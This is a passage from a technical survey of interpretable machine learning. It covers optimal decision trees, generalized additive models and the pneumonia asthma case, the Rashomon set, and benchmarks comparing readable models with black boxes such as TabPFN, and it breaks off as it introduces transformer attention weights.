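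That tree is hard to find. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible trees with only 20 yes-or-no features and four levels. GOSDT avoids checking most of them by keeping upper and lower limits on the loss of each part of a tree. If the lowest possible loss after one split is higher than the loss another split is guaranteed to achieve, the algorithm discards every tree that begins with the worse split.

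Babbar and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, and up to 10 points more accurate on some datasets. Van der Linden and colleagues tested both kinds on 109 real datasets and point out that earlier claims like this depended on giving both methods the same depth limit. They conclude that the main advantage of optimal trees is that they are smaller but still competitive in accuracy.

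The number of features and levels now limits the search for an optimal tree much more than the number of rows does. Early methods for finding optimal trees could handle a few hundred rows, and current ones can handle hundreds of thousands. *RS-ORT* (2025) reports that a 2023 method found provably optimal trees for numeric predictions on datasets of two million rows. But in the worst case, the number of subproblems grows as $(2k)^d$ for $k$ features and $d$ levels, which is 320 billion for 100 features and five levels.

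Babbar and colleagues found that greedy choices do the most damage near the top of a tree and very little near the leaves. To save time, their algorithm, SPLIT, considers all combinations of tests for the top levels while assuming greedy choices below, then replaces the greedy lower branches with optimal ones. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, looks only one level ahead at a time, and its running time grows as $k^2d^2$. On bicycle rental data, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT about one, with similar results on new data. Neither SPLIT nor LicketySPLIT guarantees the best tree.

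Numeric features make the search harder because each can have thousands of possible thresholds. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026), in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, report that ConTree, a leading exact algorithm for such data, is practical only to a depth of three or four. Their own algorithm, CA-ConTree, starts from greedy choices and gradually explores alternatives, so it has a reasonable tree ready whenever it has to stop. They gave each algorithm ten minutes to build trees with up to six levels. These are some of the accuracies on held-out data:

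| Dataset | Training rows | C4.5 (greedy) | ConTree | CA-ConTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 196,045 | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Magic | 15,216 | 84.1% | 71.6% | 85.4% |
| EEG | 11,984 | 72.2% | 71.1% | 78.5% |
| Bean | 10,888 | 89.7% | 58.2% | 90.8% |
| Rice | 3,048 | 91.5% | 89.0% | 90.0% |

An exact algorithm that runs out of time can do much worse than a greedy one. ConTree, for example, completes the left side of a tree before starting the right, so stopping it early leaves the tree lopsided. CA-ConTree usually did better than both ConTree and the greedy algorithm, but its trees are not proven to be the best possible, and a tree with six levels can still have 64 leaves.

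Small optimal trees have other weaknesses. Billa and colleagues found GOSDT sensitive to class imbalance, meaning data in which one outcome is rare. The formula's penalty on each leaf may explain why. If only 2% of borrowers default and $\lambda$ is 0.01, a second leaf has to eliminate more than half of all errors to outweigh its penalty, so the best tree may be a single leaf that predicts everyone repays.

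Many trees often perform almost as well as the best one. On the FICO loan data, Babbar and colleagues found 528 trees whose loss was within 0.01 of the lowest. A lender can read any one of these trees, but the data support other choices of tests nearly as well. Heile and colleagues add that using only a few thresholds per numeric feature, a common way to speed up the search, can hide important features and many good trees.

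### Trees for images

Because single pixels mean so little, trees for images need more complex tests. In 2017, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton proposed a soft decision tree for recognising handwritten digits. Each node multiplies every pixel by a learned weight and adds the results to a constant. It then converts the total to a probability of going right, using the logistic function as the loan card does. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the ten digits, and the tree takes its prediction from the leaf that the image is most likely to reach.

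A tree with eight levels classified images of digits with 94.5% accuracy when it learned from the correct labels, and 96.8% when it learned to imitate the outputs of a neural network that was 99.2% accurate. A person could make sense of some of its tests. For example, one node that separated 3s from 8s gave weight to the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. Nodes near the top separate larger groups of digits, so their weights are harder to describe. Each node has one weight for each of an image's 784 pixels, so a path through eight nodes involves 6,272 weights. A reader can still follow the path but can no longer check each test by hand.

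In 2020, Alvin Wan and colleagues introduced neural-backed decision trees, which replace only the last step of a neural network with a tree. They build the tree by grouping classes that have similar weights in the network's last layer, then repeatedly merging those groups. Each node averages the weights of the classes below it, and an image follows the branch whose average best matches the features the network has computed. These trees scaled much better than the soft tree, with accuracy close to that of the original networks even on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

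However, the names of the nodes are guesses. If one branch leads to cats, dogs and horses and another to cars, trucks and ships, a person might label the node "animal or vehicle". But the network could be separating grass from roads and water, and the tree would look the same. Wan and colleagues therefore tested such labels with images of things the network had not trained on, to see whether a new kind of animal went down the "animal" branch. This can expose a wrong label, but it is an experiment on the network from outside, since the tree's structure shows only which classes the network separates at each node, not what it uses to separate them.

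## Do generalized additive models stay readable with many features and interactions?

A generalized additive model adds up contributions from its features, as a linear model does, but gives each feature a curve instead of a single weight. Its form is

$$g(E[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, $b$ is a baseline, and each $f_i$ is a shape function, the curve that gives one feature's contribution at every value of that feature. The link function $g$ puts the expected outcome on a scale where contributions can be added. For a probability, this scale is usually the log odds. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

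The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced these models in 1986. A well-known later example comes from Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, who predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. Their curve for age includes these points:

| Age | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|
| Under 50 | −0.27 |
| 70 | 0 |
| 82 | +0.20 |
| 86 | +0.35 |

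The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% risk of death. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value means a higher risk than average. A temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If all other contributions are zero, an 86-year-old with that fever has a total of −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a 30% risk. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, the total is −1.47 and the risk is 19%.

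### The asthma error

The pneumonia model grew out of a mid-1990s project in which researchers at several institutions wanted to predict patients' risk of death before admission, so that low-risk patients could stay at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, 86% of the time they ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

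The researchers also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent those with asthma home without that treatment.

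The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else might need correcting. They therefore chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Its graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. An expert can repair this by setting the graph to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since these patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana later wrote in an AAAS abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical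 Applications Such As Health Care*, that the old neural network had probably learned about chest pain too, but nobody knew because the rule-learning program had no rule about it.

The findings on chest pain and lung disease are better evidence for the value of readable curves than the asthma finding, because the team already knew to look for asthma. Other graphs revealed oddities in the records. The heart rate curve, for example, was strangely flat between 40 and 120, a range in which no patient had a recorded value. Staff had apparently entered every normal heart rate as 0.

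The graphs showed which patterns to investigate, but people had to explain them. Whether the asthma curve is an error also depends on the model's purpose. In slides for a talk on black-box models, Caruana (2022) said the original model was good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under current care, but needed repair before anyone used it to choose treatments.

Researchers can't confirm such a repair by measuring accuracy on past records, because the asthma patients in those records received intensive care. Setting one graph to zero may also leave part of the effect in the curves for related features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease.

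### Choosing which pairs to keep

Separate curves cannot represent an interaction. In the pneumonia data, risk rises with age for patients without cancer but falls with age for patients who have it. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms of the form $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$, which a reader can view as a heat map with one feature on each axis. The number of possible terms grows quickly:

| Features | Possible pairs | Possible triplets |
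|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 46 | 1,035 | 15,180 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million |

The pneumonia model is an early form of the explainable boosting machine, which builds its curves from small decision trees that each use only one feature. The algorithm cycles through the features, adding a tree for each to correct a little of the remaining error. Because the trees for age depend only on age, even thousands of them add up to one curve that a person can read, unlike the trees in an ordinary boosted ensemble.

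The algorithm first fits the single-feature curves. It then ranks all possible pairs of features by how well they explain the remaining errors and keeps the top few, using cross-validation to choose how many. For pneumonia, it kept ten of the 1,035 pairs, giving 56 graphs in total.

Even a few pairwise interactions make a model harder to read. To see how cancer affects the prediction for a 30-year-old, a reader has to combine the curve for age, the graph for cancer and the heat map for both. A heat map can also absorb effects that belong in the single-feature curves, unless the training method prevents it. *BAM* (2026) describes pairwise functions as hard to interpret intuitively when they can take any shape. Its method restricts each one to an ellipse, and a reader can get the ellipse's position and shape directly from the learned parameters.

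Other recent work looks for better ways to choose pairs. *LIT-LVM* (2025) points out that the possible pairs often outnumber the training examples, so a model that includes them all can overfit even with a lasso penalty. A common shortcut considers only pairs of features that are each useful on their own, but this can miss features that matter only in combination. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses large pretrained models to choose the pairs.

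### A model with 4,456 graphs

Caruana and colleagues also built a much larger model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It used 3,956 features and records of 195,901 patients, and had 4,456 terms. They examined only the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients.

Caruana and colleagues say that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, so a doctor can get a useful account of a prediction by sorting the terms by their contribution. One patient had a 93% predicted risk of returning to the hospital. The four terms that contributed most were counts of hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the last year, ten in the last six months and four in the last three months. Next came large amounts of an antibiotic and a heart drug.

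Finding the next asthma error is harder, because it could be in any of the graphs. Looking through all of them at ten seconds each would take more than 12 hours. A hospital could spare the time, but whoever reads the graphs would need to know what a plausible curve looks like for thousands of drugs, tests and diagnoses. Sorting the terms by importance would help, although an error that affects only a small group of patients might be far down the list.

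### Neural networks that draw curves

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) replaced the trees with small neural networks, one for each feature. A typical network takes a single number, passes it through layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, and outputs that feature's contribution. It has 6,401 parameters, but nobody has to read them, because a graph of the network's output against its input shows exactly how the model uses that feature.

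Neural networks make additive models easier to extend. Agarwal and colleagues trained a model on the COMPAS re-arrest data with separate outputs for men and women, and its curves for race differed between the two. They also suggest training with race included and then setting its curve to zero, because other features could take over its effect if race were left out from the start.

The size of these models grows with the number of features. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, reduced it by building all the curves from the same set of basic shapes:

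$$f_i(x_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} a_{ik}\, h_k(x_i)$$

One network computes the $B$ shared shapes $h_k$, typically 100 of them, and each feature has its own coefficients $a_{ik}$ for combining them. An extra feature then needs about 100 new parameters instead of about 6,400. The parameter counts show when this pays off:

| Dataset | Features | Neural additive model | Neural basis model |
|---|---|---|---|
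| California house prices | 8 | 54,000 | 65,000 |
| FICO loans | 39 | 262,000 | 68,000 |
| Forest cover types | 54 | 363,000 | 70,000 |
| Newsgroup posts | 146,016 | 984 million | 18 million |

The shared shapes also made the curves more consistent across training runs. Radenovic and colleagues trained each kind of model on the house prices 100 times, from different random starting points. The curves' average standard deviation across runs was 0.99 for neural additive models and 0.20 for neural basis models. Most of the disagreement was in regions with few data points. Readers are less likely to mistake a random wiggle for a pattern when the curves are more consistent, though consistent curves are not necessarily more accurate.

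A reader can plot any curve in the newsgroup model, but could hardly look through all 146,016. A single post contains only about 150 of the words, so one prediction is much easier to inspect. Radenovic and colleagues say their method can handle up to about 10,000 features when most values are non-zero, or a million when most are zero. With more features, it would need to select among them first. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) adds this step to both kinds of model.

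Pairs of features were not always enough to match the accuracy of an unrestricted model. On the forest data, a neural basis model with pairs was 89% accurate, compared with 97% for an unrestricted neural network. Adding triplets raised the neural basis model's accuracy to 96%, but Radenovic and colleagues do not consider triplets interpretable because they are very hard to visualise.

### SPAM and its test with people

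The same three researchers found a way to include every pair without storing a separate weight for each. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, call their method SPAM, for Scalable Polynomial Additive Models. It relies on the fact that squaring a weighted sum produces all the pairs at once:

$$(2x_1 + 3x_2)^2 = 4x_1^2 + 12x_1x_2 + 9x_2^2$$

The two weights on the left determine the weight of 12 on the pair. In its simplest form, a SPAM model with pairs is a linear model plus several such squares:

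$$P(x) = b + u \cdot x + \sum_{k=1}^{r} \lambda_k (v_k \cdot x)^2$$

Each $v_k$ is a list with one weight per feature, and $\lambda_k$ sets how much the $k$th square counts. The newsgroup data has 146,016 features, which form about 10.7 billion possible pairs. A hundred squares would cover them all with about 14.6 million weights. Adding cubes covers triplets in the same way. Using so few weights works only if a modest number of squares can approximate the true interactions, which is plausible when features are correlated.

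A program can recover the weight of any pair by expanding the squares, so a reader can list the pairs that contribute most to a prediction. But the weights are no longer independent. Changing one feature's entry in $v_k$ changes the weight of every pair that includes that feature, so an engineer has to add a separate term to correct only one pair.

SPAM also has a version that first passes each feature through its own curve, but Dubey and colleagues report newsgroup results only for the version without curves, so the largest SPAM model is a polynomial with no shape functions to inspect. A penalty can remove many of the feature pairs. On a dataset of bird photographs with 278 named attributes, 6% of the possible pairs were enough for competitive accuracy, but that is still about 2,300 pairs.

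Dubey and colleagues then tested whether people could use SPAM's explanations to predict its decisions. Each explanation listed the seven features or feature pairs that contributed most. The researchers recruited 150 online participants for each experiment and showed each one eight bird photographs with explanations, four for each of two species the model had predicted. Participants then saw only the explanations for five new photographs and guessed which species the model had chosen.

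Participants were right 71% of the time with SPAM, 67% with a linear model, and 65% with LIME, a post-hoc method, applied to a neural network. Guessing would give 50%. SPAM's explanations contained 3.1 feature pairs on average, so they did not seem to confuse people. For both SPAM and LIME, accuracy was highest when explanations had seven terms and fell when they were longer.

The advantage over the linear model was small, with a p-value of 0.038. Dubey and colleagues also counted only participants who got the first answer right, which half of all random guessers would do. Participants saw only the top of a sorted list, so the test measured how well they could use a short extract from a large model, not whether they could understand the whole model or find a fault in it.

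### When one curve can replace another

The readmission model divided the effect of frequent hospital stays among four overlapping counts. It could have divided it differently and made almost the same predictions. This is an example of concurvity, which occurs when a curve of one feature can be closely matched by curves of others. If $h(x_1) \approx k(x_2)$, then for any number $\Delta$

$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) \approx \big[f_1(x_1) + \Delta h(x_1)\big] + \big[f_2(x_2) - \Delta k(x_2)\big]$$

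The predictions barely change, but both graphs do.

In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) give an example of related features that an ordinary correlation check would miss. Suppose one feature is how far a patient's temperature is above or below normal, recorded as a positive or negative number, and another is the absolute value of that number. If positive and negative deviations are equally common, the two features can have zero correlation. Yet if risk depends on the size of the deviation, a model can use a V-shaped curve for the first feature, a straight line for the second, or any mixture of the two.

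Siems and colleagues trained a neural additive model on California house prices from 60 random starting points. The contributions of two features, the number of households and the population, largely cancelled each other out, so each curve seemed to show a strong effect that was barely present in the predictions. Siems and colleagues then penalized the average correlation between pairs of contributions. Both curves became nearly flat and the importance of each feature varied less between runs, but prediction error rose by about 10%.

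Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, doubt that this solves the problem. If two features are identical, the penalty makes the model keep one arbitrarily, much as the lasso does. The penalty also measures only linear correlation, so the remaining curves can still depend on each other nonlinearly. In one simulation, replacing a feature that directly affected the outcome with one that affected it only indirectly raised the test error from 0.528 to just 0.539. They recommend giving experts several good models instead of one and letting the experts choose the features.

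Concurvity could make some automated analyses easier. *Additive Models Explained* (2025), which studies how much computation it takes to explain additive models, suggests that strongly related curves may behave almost like a single curve. This would not help a person who wants to know which feature matters.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

The choice of training algorithm can change the curves as well. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several algorithms on ten datasets. On the COMPAS data, three additive models performed almost equally well, ranking people who were re-arrested above those who weren't between 74.2% and 74.5% of the time, but their curves differed. The model built from splines (smooth curves) showed a strong effect of race, while a variant of the explainable boosting machine showed almost none. The spline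 model also showed risk rising steeply with time spent in jail, while a third model had a flat line for it.

The boosting variant differed from the standard version only in that it always added a tree for the feature that reduced the error most, instead of cycling through all the features. It therefore relied on a few strong features, which can carry the effects of weaker ones correlated with them. An auditor who saw its flat curve for race might wrongly conclude that race had no connection with the predictions. Using fewer features can also hurt small groups. On census data about income, the variant's loss was 5% higher than the standard version's overall but 19% higher for people whose race the census recorded as "other".

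Other differences came from the shapes each algorithm could fit. In data on intensive-care patients, the boosting machine found a sudden drop in risk at a blood-oxygen score of exactly 332. Patients without a measurement, who were usually healthier, had been given this score because it was the average. The spline model smoothed over the drop and underestimated the risk of other patients with similar scores.

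The boosting machine also showed dips in risk at blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, which are probably thresholds for more aggressive treatment. But when Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based methods still produced a jump at 225. So a jump may come from the data or the algorithm, and readers can't tell which from the graph alone. Chang and colleagues, who include Caruana, still recommend tree-based methods as the best overall compromise.

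*The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) reports closer agreement between the curves from four ways of fitting an additive model to data on small census areas. The curves differ mainly at extreme values, where there are few examples. The paper concludes that if two methods disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished training. This check is useful but doesn't apply to strongly correlated features, where several sets of curves can fit equally well even after training is complete.

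Each curve still describes its own model exactly, as a linear model's weights do, so a lender can use it to explain a rejection. But a researcher cannot rely on it in the same way to learn whether race or time in jail affects re-arrest.

### Images and text

Agarwal and colleagues note that additive models are interpretable only if their features are, which rules out using single pixels as features. Adding interactions between pairs of pixels doesn't help much, since a bird's outline involves hundreds of pixels at once.

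Words are better features than pixels, and the newsgroup models have a separate curve for each word. But the input records only how prominent each word is in a post, not where it appears. A nearby "not" has no effect on the curve for "good". A term for the pair can reflect that both words are present, but it can't distinguish "not good" from "good, but not cheap".

To identify birds in photographs, Radenovic and Dubey's teams first used a deep network to detect 278 attributes, such as orange legs or striped wings, then trained additive models on the results. A reader can follow how the attributes add up to a species, but not how the network detected them. A second collection, with 1,486 kinds of birds, had no detailed attribute labels, so the researchers reused the detectors trained on the first. Without those labels, they could not directly check whether the detectors still identified the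 attributes correctly.

Some models combine an image with ordinary features by giving the whole image one term in the sum, which can produce concurvity between the image and those features. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers images that show something another feature also records, such as a visible artefact. If the image completely determines that feature, no amount of data can separate their effects. If the strongest possible correlation between functions of the two is $\rho < 1$, the error in the image's estimated effect can be up to $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the model's avoidable prediction error. That factor is 2.3 for a correlation of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99, so a model can predict well and still estimate the image's contribution poorly.

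## Must a readable model be less accurate?

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) disputes the common belief in machine learning that complex models always predict better than readable ones. It cites an older finding by David Hand that, on a widely used collection of datasets, simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Either side can use that figure, because the remaining gap may matter a great deal in medicine or lending.

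*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) defends a narrower version of the common belief that readable models are less accurate. It argues that additive models can compete with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but are likely to lose accuracy where high-order interactions dominate. Rudin's main theoretical reason for doubting that readable models must be less accurate on tabular data concerns how many good models a dataset allows.

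### The Rashomon set

Breiman, who preferred forests to trees, also noticed that very different models can fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose loss is close to the lowest possible:

$$R(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

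Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models, $L$ measures loss, $f^*$ is the best model and $\epsilon$ sets how close a model's loss must be to that of $f^*$. An analyst can set $\epsilon$ as a fixed amount or as a percentage of the lowest loss. The 528 decision trees that Babbar and colleagues found for the FICO loan data form such a set.

Rudin argues that limited data can rarely single out one best model, so many models come close to the best while making different predictions. If this set is large and varied enough, it probably includes some models that simpler ones can approximate well, and those simpler models also come close to the best.

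Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), prove that such models exist under certain assumptions. To illustrate the reasoning, suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debt exceeds a certain percentage of income, and every cut-off from 37.2% to 41.9% is nearly as accurate as the best one. If whole numbers count as simple, the lender can choose 38, 39, 40 or 41. If only cut-offs from 37.2% to 37.8% were that accurate, none of them would be a whole number.

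*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the general form. If every complex model has a simpler one within distance $\delta$, and the Rashomon set has room for $k$ separate balls of radius $\delta$, then the set contains at least $k$ simpler models, one in each ball. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.5 and the first range is 4.7 wide, so it has room for four balls.

The same paper shows a single decision tree for the FICO data that is 72.3% accurate on new cases, about the same as the best boosted trees and deep networks. But proving that a simpler model exists doesn't help anyone find it, and the search for small optimal trees can be very slow. The simpler model may also be hard to read. For example, a lower-degree polynomial counts as simpler but may still have thousands of terms.

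### Why noise helps simple models

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) traces large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning variation in outcomes that the features can't predict. A short calculation shows one way this can happen. If chance flips a share $\rho$ of all yes-or-no outcomes, a model with accuracy $a$ on the original outcomes has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\rho) + (1-a)\rho = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,a$$

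Suppose a complex model is 95% accurate without noise and a simple one is 90% accurate. If noise randomly flips 30% of outcomes, their accuracies become 68% and 66%. The gap falls from five points to two, so someone who treats models within three points of each other as equally good would now accept the simple one.

The paper concludes that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity generally don't occur together, provided that simple functions can approximate complex ones well enough. It adds that the effect may be weaker in problems with little noise. The amount of data probably matters too. Some models are in the Rashomon set only because there are too few examples to tell them apart from the best one, and more data would remove them but wouldn't reduce the noise in the outcomes.

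The approximation condition can fail even for tables, as it did on Radenovic and colleagues' forest data, where an additive model needed triplets to come close to an unrestricted neural network. It fails more clearly for images, because a small tree over raw pixels is far less accurate than a good image classifier. People also agree on what most photographs show, so there is little noise to hide the difference. Single words are similarly poor features for many language tasks. The argument therefore doesn't support expecting a short formula over pixels or words to match a deep network. Whether models with better features could do so remains open, and researchers have to measure directly how much accuracy a language model loses when named concepts are added.

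Training several very different kinds of model on the same data is a practical test for a large Rashomon set, according to Rudin and colleagues. If the models all perform about equally well, a simple model is more likely to match them.

### Comparing readable models with one another

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, one of the largest comparisons of interpretable methods, Billa and colleagues tested 16 methods on 216 real datasets. Nine of the methods predicted numbers and seven predicted yes-or-no outcomes. To keep the models readable, they set several restrictions, including a limit of six levels on trees.

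The methods ranked fairly clearly on numeric predictions. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best, and linear models did worst. On yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines did slightly better than the rest, but most of the other methods performed too similarly to rank.

Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but fell behind the other methods in accuracy as the number of examples grew. Its formulas stayed short and readable, and more training time did not help. Billa and colleagues suspect that the procedure for choosing a formula penalized length too heavily, so the formulas missed finer patterns in large datasets.

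The study includes no black-box models, so it can show which readable method is best but not how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing it. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) addressed that question for additive models. Billa and colleagues describe the Kruschel results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, but note that the Kruschel study used a narrower selection of datasets and left out other kinds of readable model.

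### Comparing readable models with black boxes

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of model on the same 51 datasets, chosen from 1,053 in earlier benchmarks because they represented realistic prediction tasks and met the study's quality standards. The 16 methods tested included linear models, explainable boosting machines, boosted trees and neural networks.

Their main ranking uses Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. With tuning and ensembling, the best neural network scored 1,569, the boosted-tree program LightGBM 1,532, explainable boosting machines 1,292 and linear models 919. With its 240-point lead, LightGBM should beat an explainable boosting machine on about four datasets in five.

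Elo scores count wins, however small. The next table gives the actual results on seven of the datasets, as the share of the time that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Each figure is the best among a method's default, tuned and ensembled versions, and the last column gives the best single black-box method:

| Dataset | Rows | Linear | Explainable boosting | Best black box |
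|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 78.1% | 79.0% | 79.6% |
| "Is this a good customer?" | 1,723 | 73.8% | 75.1% | 74.8% |
| FICO home-equity loans | 10,459 | 78.6% | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| Coupons offered to drivers | 12,684 | 73.5% | 80.7% | 85.2% |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 74.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% |
| Airline satisfaction | 129,880 | 96.5% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| "Give Me Some Credit" | 150,000 | 84.1% | 86.5% | 86.7% |

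On the four credit datasets, the additive model is at most 0.6 points behind, and the gap is no larger with 150,000 rows than with 1,000. Loan default is hard to predict from a lender's records, so these results fit the argument about noise. Airline satisfaction is much more predictable, and the gap is only 0.9 points, but the additive model ranks a pair of customers wrongly nearly three times as often as the best black box. The coupon data show that noise isn't the only factor. No model comes close to perfect on them, but the additive model is still 4.5 points behind, perhaps because a driver's choice depends on combinations of the offer, the time and the destination.

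The gaps vary even more for numeric predictions. On medical insurance costs, the explainable boosting machine had the lowest error of any single method. Its error was 15% higher than the best black box's on California house prices and 20% higher on diamond prices. On noise from aircraft wing sections, it was 80% higher, although that dataset has only 1,503 rows. The number of rows is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a readable model loses.

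Even these figures may overstate the accuracy of readable models. Erickson and colleagues combined eight copies of most models, each trained on a different part of the data, so a single additive model could do slightly worse. They also didn't include any small decision trees. Billa and colleagues did, but they had no black-box model for comparison, so neither benchmark measures how much accuracy is lost by using a tree small enough to work through by hand.

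### The newest black boxes for tables

For years, boosted trees were the standard choice for accurate predictions from tables. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), tabular foundation models now frequently beat them on small and medium-sized datasets. These models are neural networks trained on a huge number of tables, and they can make predictions for a new table without further training.

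The best-known family is TabPFN. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a version with 53 million parameters for classification, trained entirely on artificial tables. A user gives it a table of past cases with known outcomes and the new cases to predict. The network processes each column, then compresses each row into a list of numbers. It compares the new rows with the old ones and predicts a weighted average of the old outcomes. The first TabPFN could handle about 1,000 rows, while this one can handle up to a million if there are no more than 200 features.

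Prior Labs compared it with tuned ensembles of boosted trees on the TabArena datasets. The figures below show how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset was, on average, so smaller numbers are better:

| Model | 500 to 10,000 rows | 10,000 to 100,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 with extra computation | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| TabPFN-3 | 8.1% | 4.1% |
| CatBoost | 15.6% | 7.4% |
| LightGBM | 15.5% | 9.2% |
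| XGBoost | 16.5% | 9.3% |

TabPFN-3 leads in both groups, with a larger lead on the smaller tables. On a separate set of 13 datasets with up to a million rows, it also beat boosted trees that had been tuned for eight hours. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026, every method in TabArena's top ten was either a tabular foundation model or an automated system that combines several models.

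These comparisons don't include readable models, but the gap has probably widened for them too. In the original TabArena results, the best method's error was on average 8.3% lower than LightGBM's and 14.4% lower than the explainable boosting machine's. By May 2026, the gap for LightGBM had grown to 13.6% because its competitors had improved, and additive models such as the explainable boosting machine face the same new competitors.

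TabPFN-3 wins more consistently, but not always by much. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) finds that it ranked borrowers better than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets, the kind of task where additive models were already close to the best black boxes. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 lost to XGBoost on two hospital datasets, scoring 0.792 to XGBoost's 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.759 to its 0.792 on eICU. On smaller datasets about diabetes and heart disease, TabPFN-3 was ahead by 0.014 and 0.016.

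The last step of TabPFN-3 only averages the outcomes of past cases, but it is less readable than it may look because the weights in that average depend on lists of numbers that the network computes in its earlier layers. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), researchers have a very limited understanding of how such models compute their predictions. Prior Labs offers faster post-hoc explanations. For companies whose regulators require a familiar type of model, it can also train an ensemble of trees to imitate TabPFN-3, though such an ensemble is not necessarily readable, because it can have thousands of leaves.

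For tabular data, then, the accuracy lost by using a readable model depends on the task. An additive model may lose only a few tenths of a point on loan defaults but have nearly twice the error on precise physical measurements. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then trying an additive model and more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step. A lender or hospital that does this can decide whether the extra accuracy justifies using a model that nobody can read.

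## Do attention weights show what a transformer relies on?

Language models have no named variables to put on a scorecard, but a transformer's attention weights seem easy to interpret. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head's attention weights are the proportions in which it draws on those positions. If a head at the word "it" puts 90% of its weight on "dog", a reader might conclude that the model takes "it" to mean the dog. The model also uses these weights in its computation, so they look like a built-in explanation rather than one added afterwards.

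### From word alignments to attention

Attention began in machine translation. Earlier neural systems compressed each sentence into a single list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a system that kept a separate hidden state for each word of the source sentence. To choose each word of the translation, the system took a weighted average of these hidden states, with weights that added up to 1.

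A grid of these weights looked like a table showing which words translated which. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it matched "zone" with "Area", skipping "European" and "Economic". For the "l'" in "l'homme", it drew on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the French article depends on the noun. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) counts more than 20 uses of "alignment" and only three of "attention" in the paper that presented the system.

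Attention weights never corresponded exactly to individual words, because each hidden state also summarised the surrounding words. A weight on "Area" was therefore a weight on a summary centred on "Area". *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) examined whether the weights' departures from word alignments were errors or useful behaviour.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around attention. Each head turns every hidden state into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, and then computes

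$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

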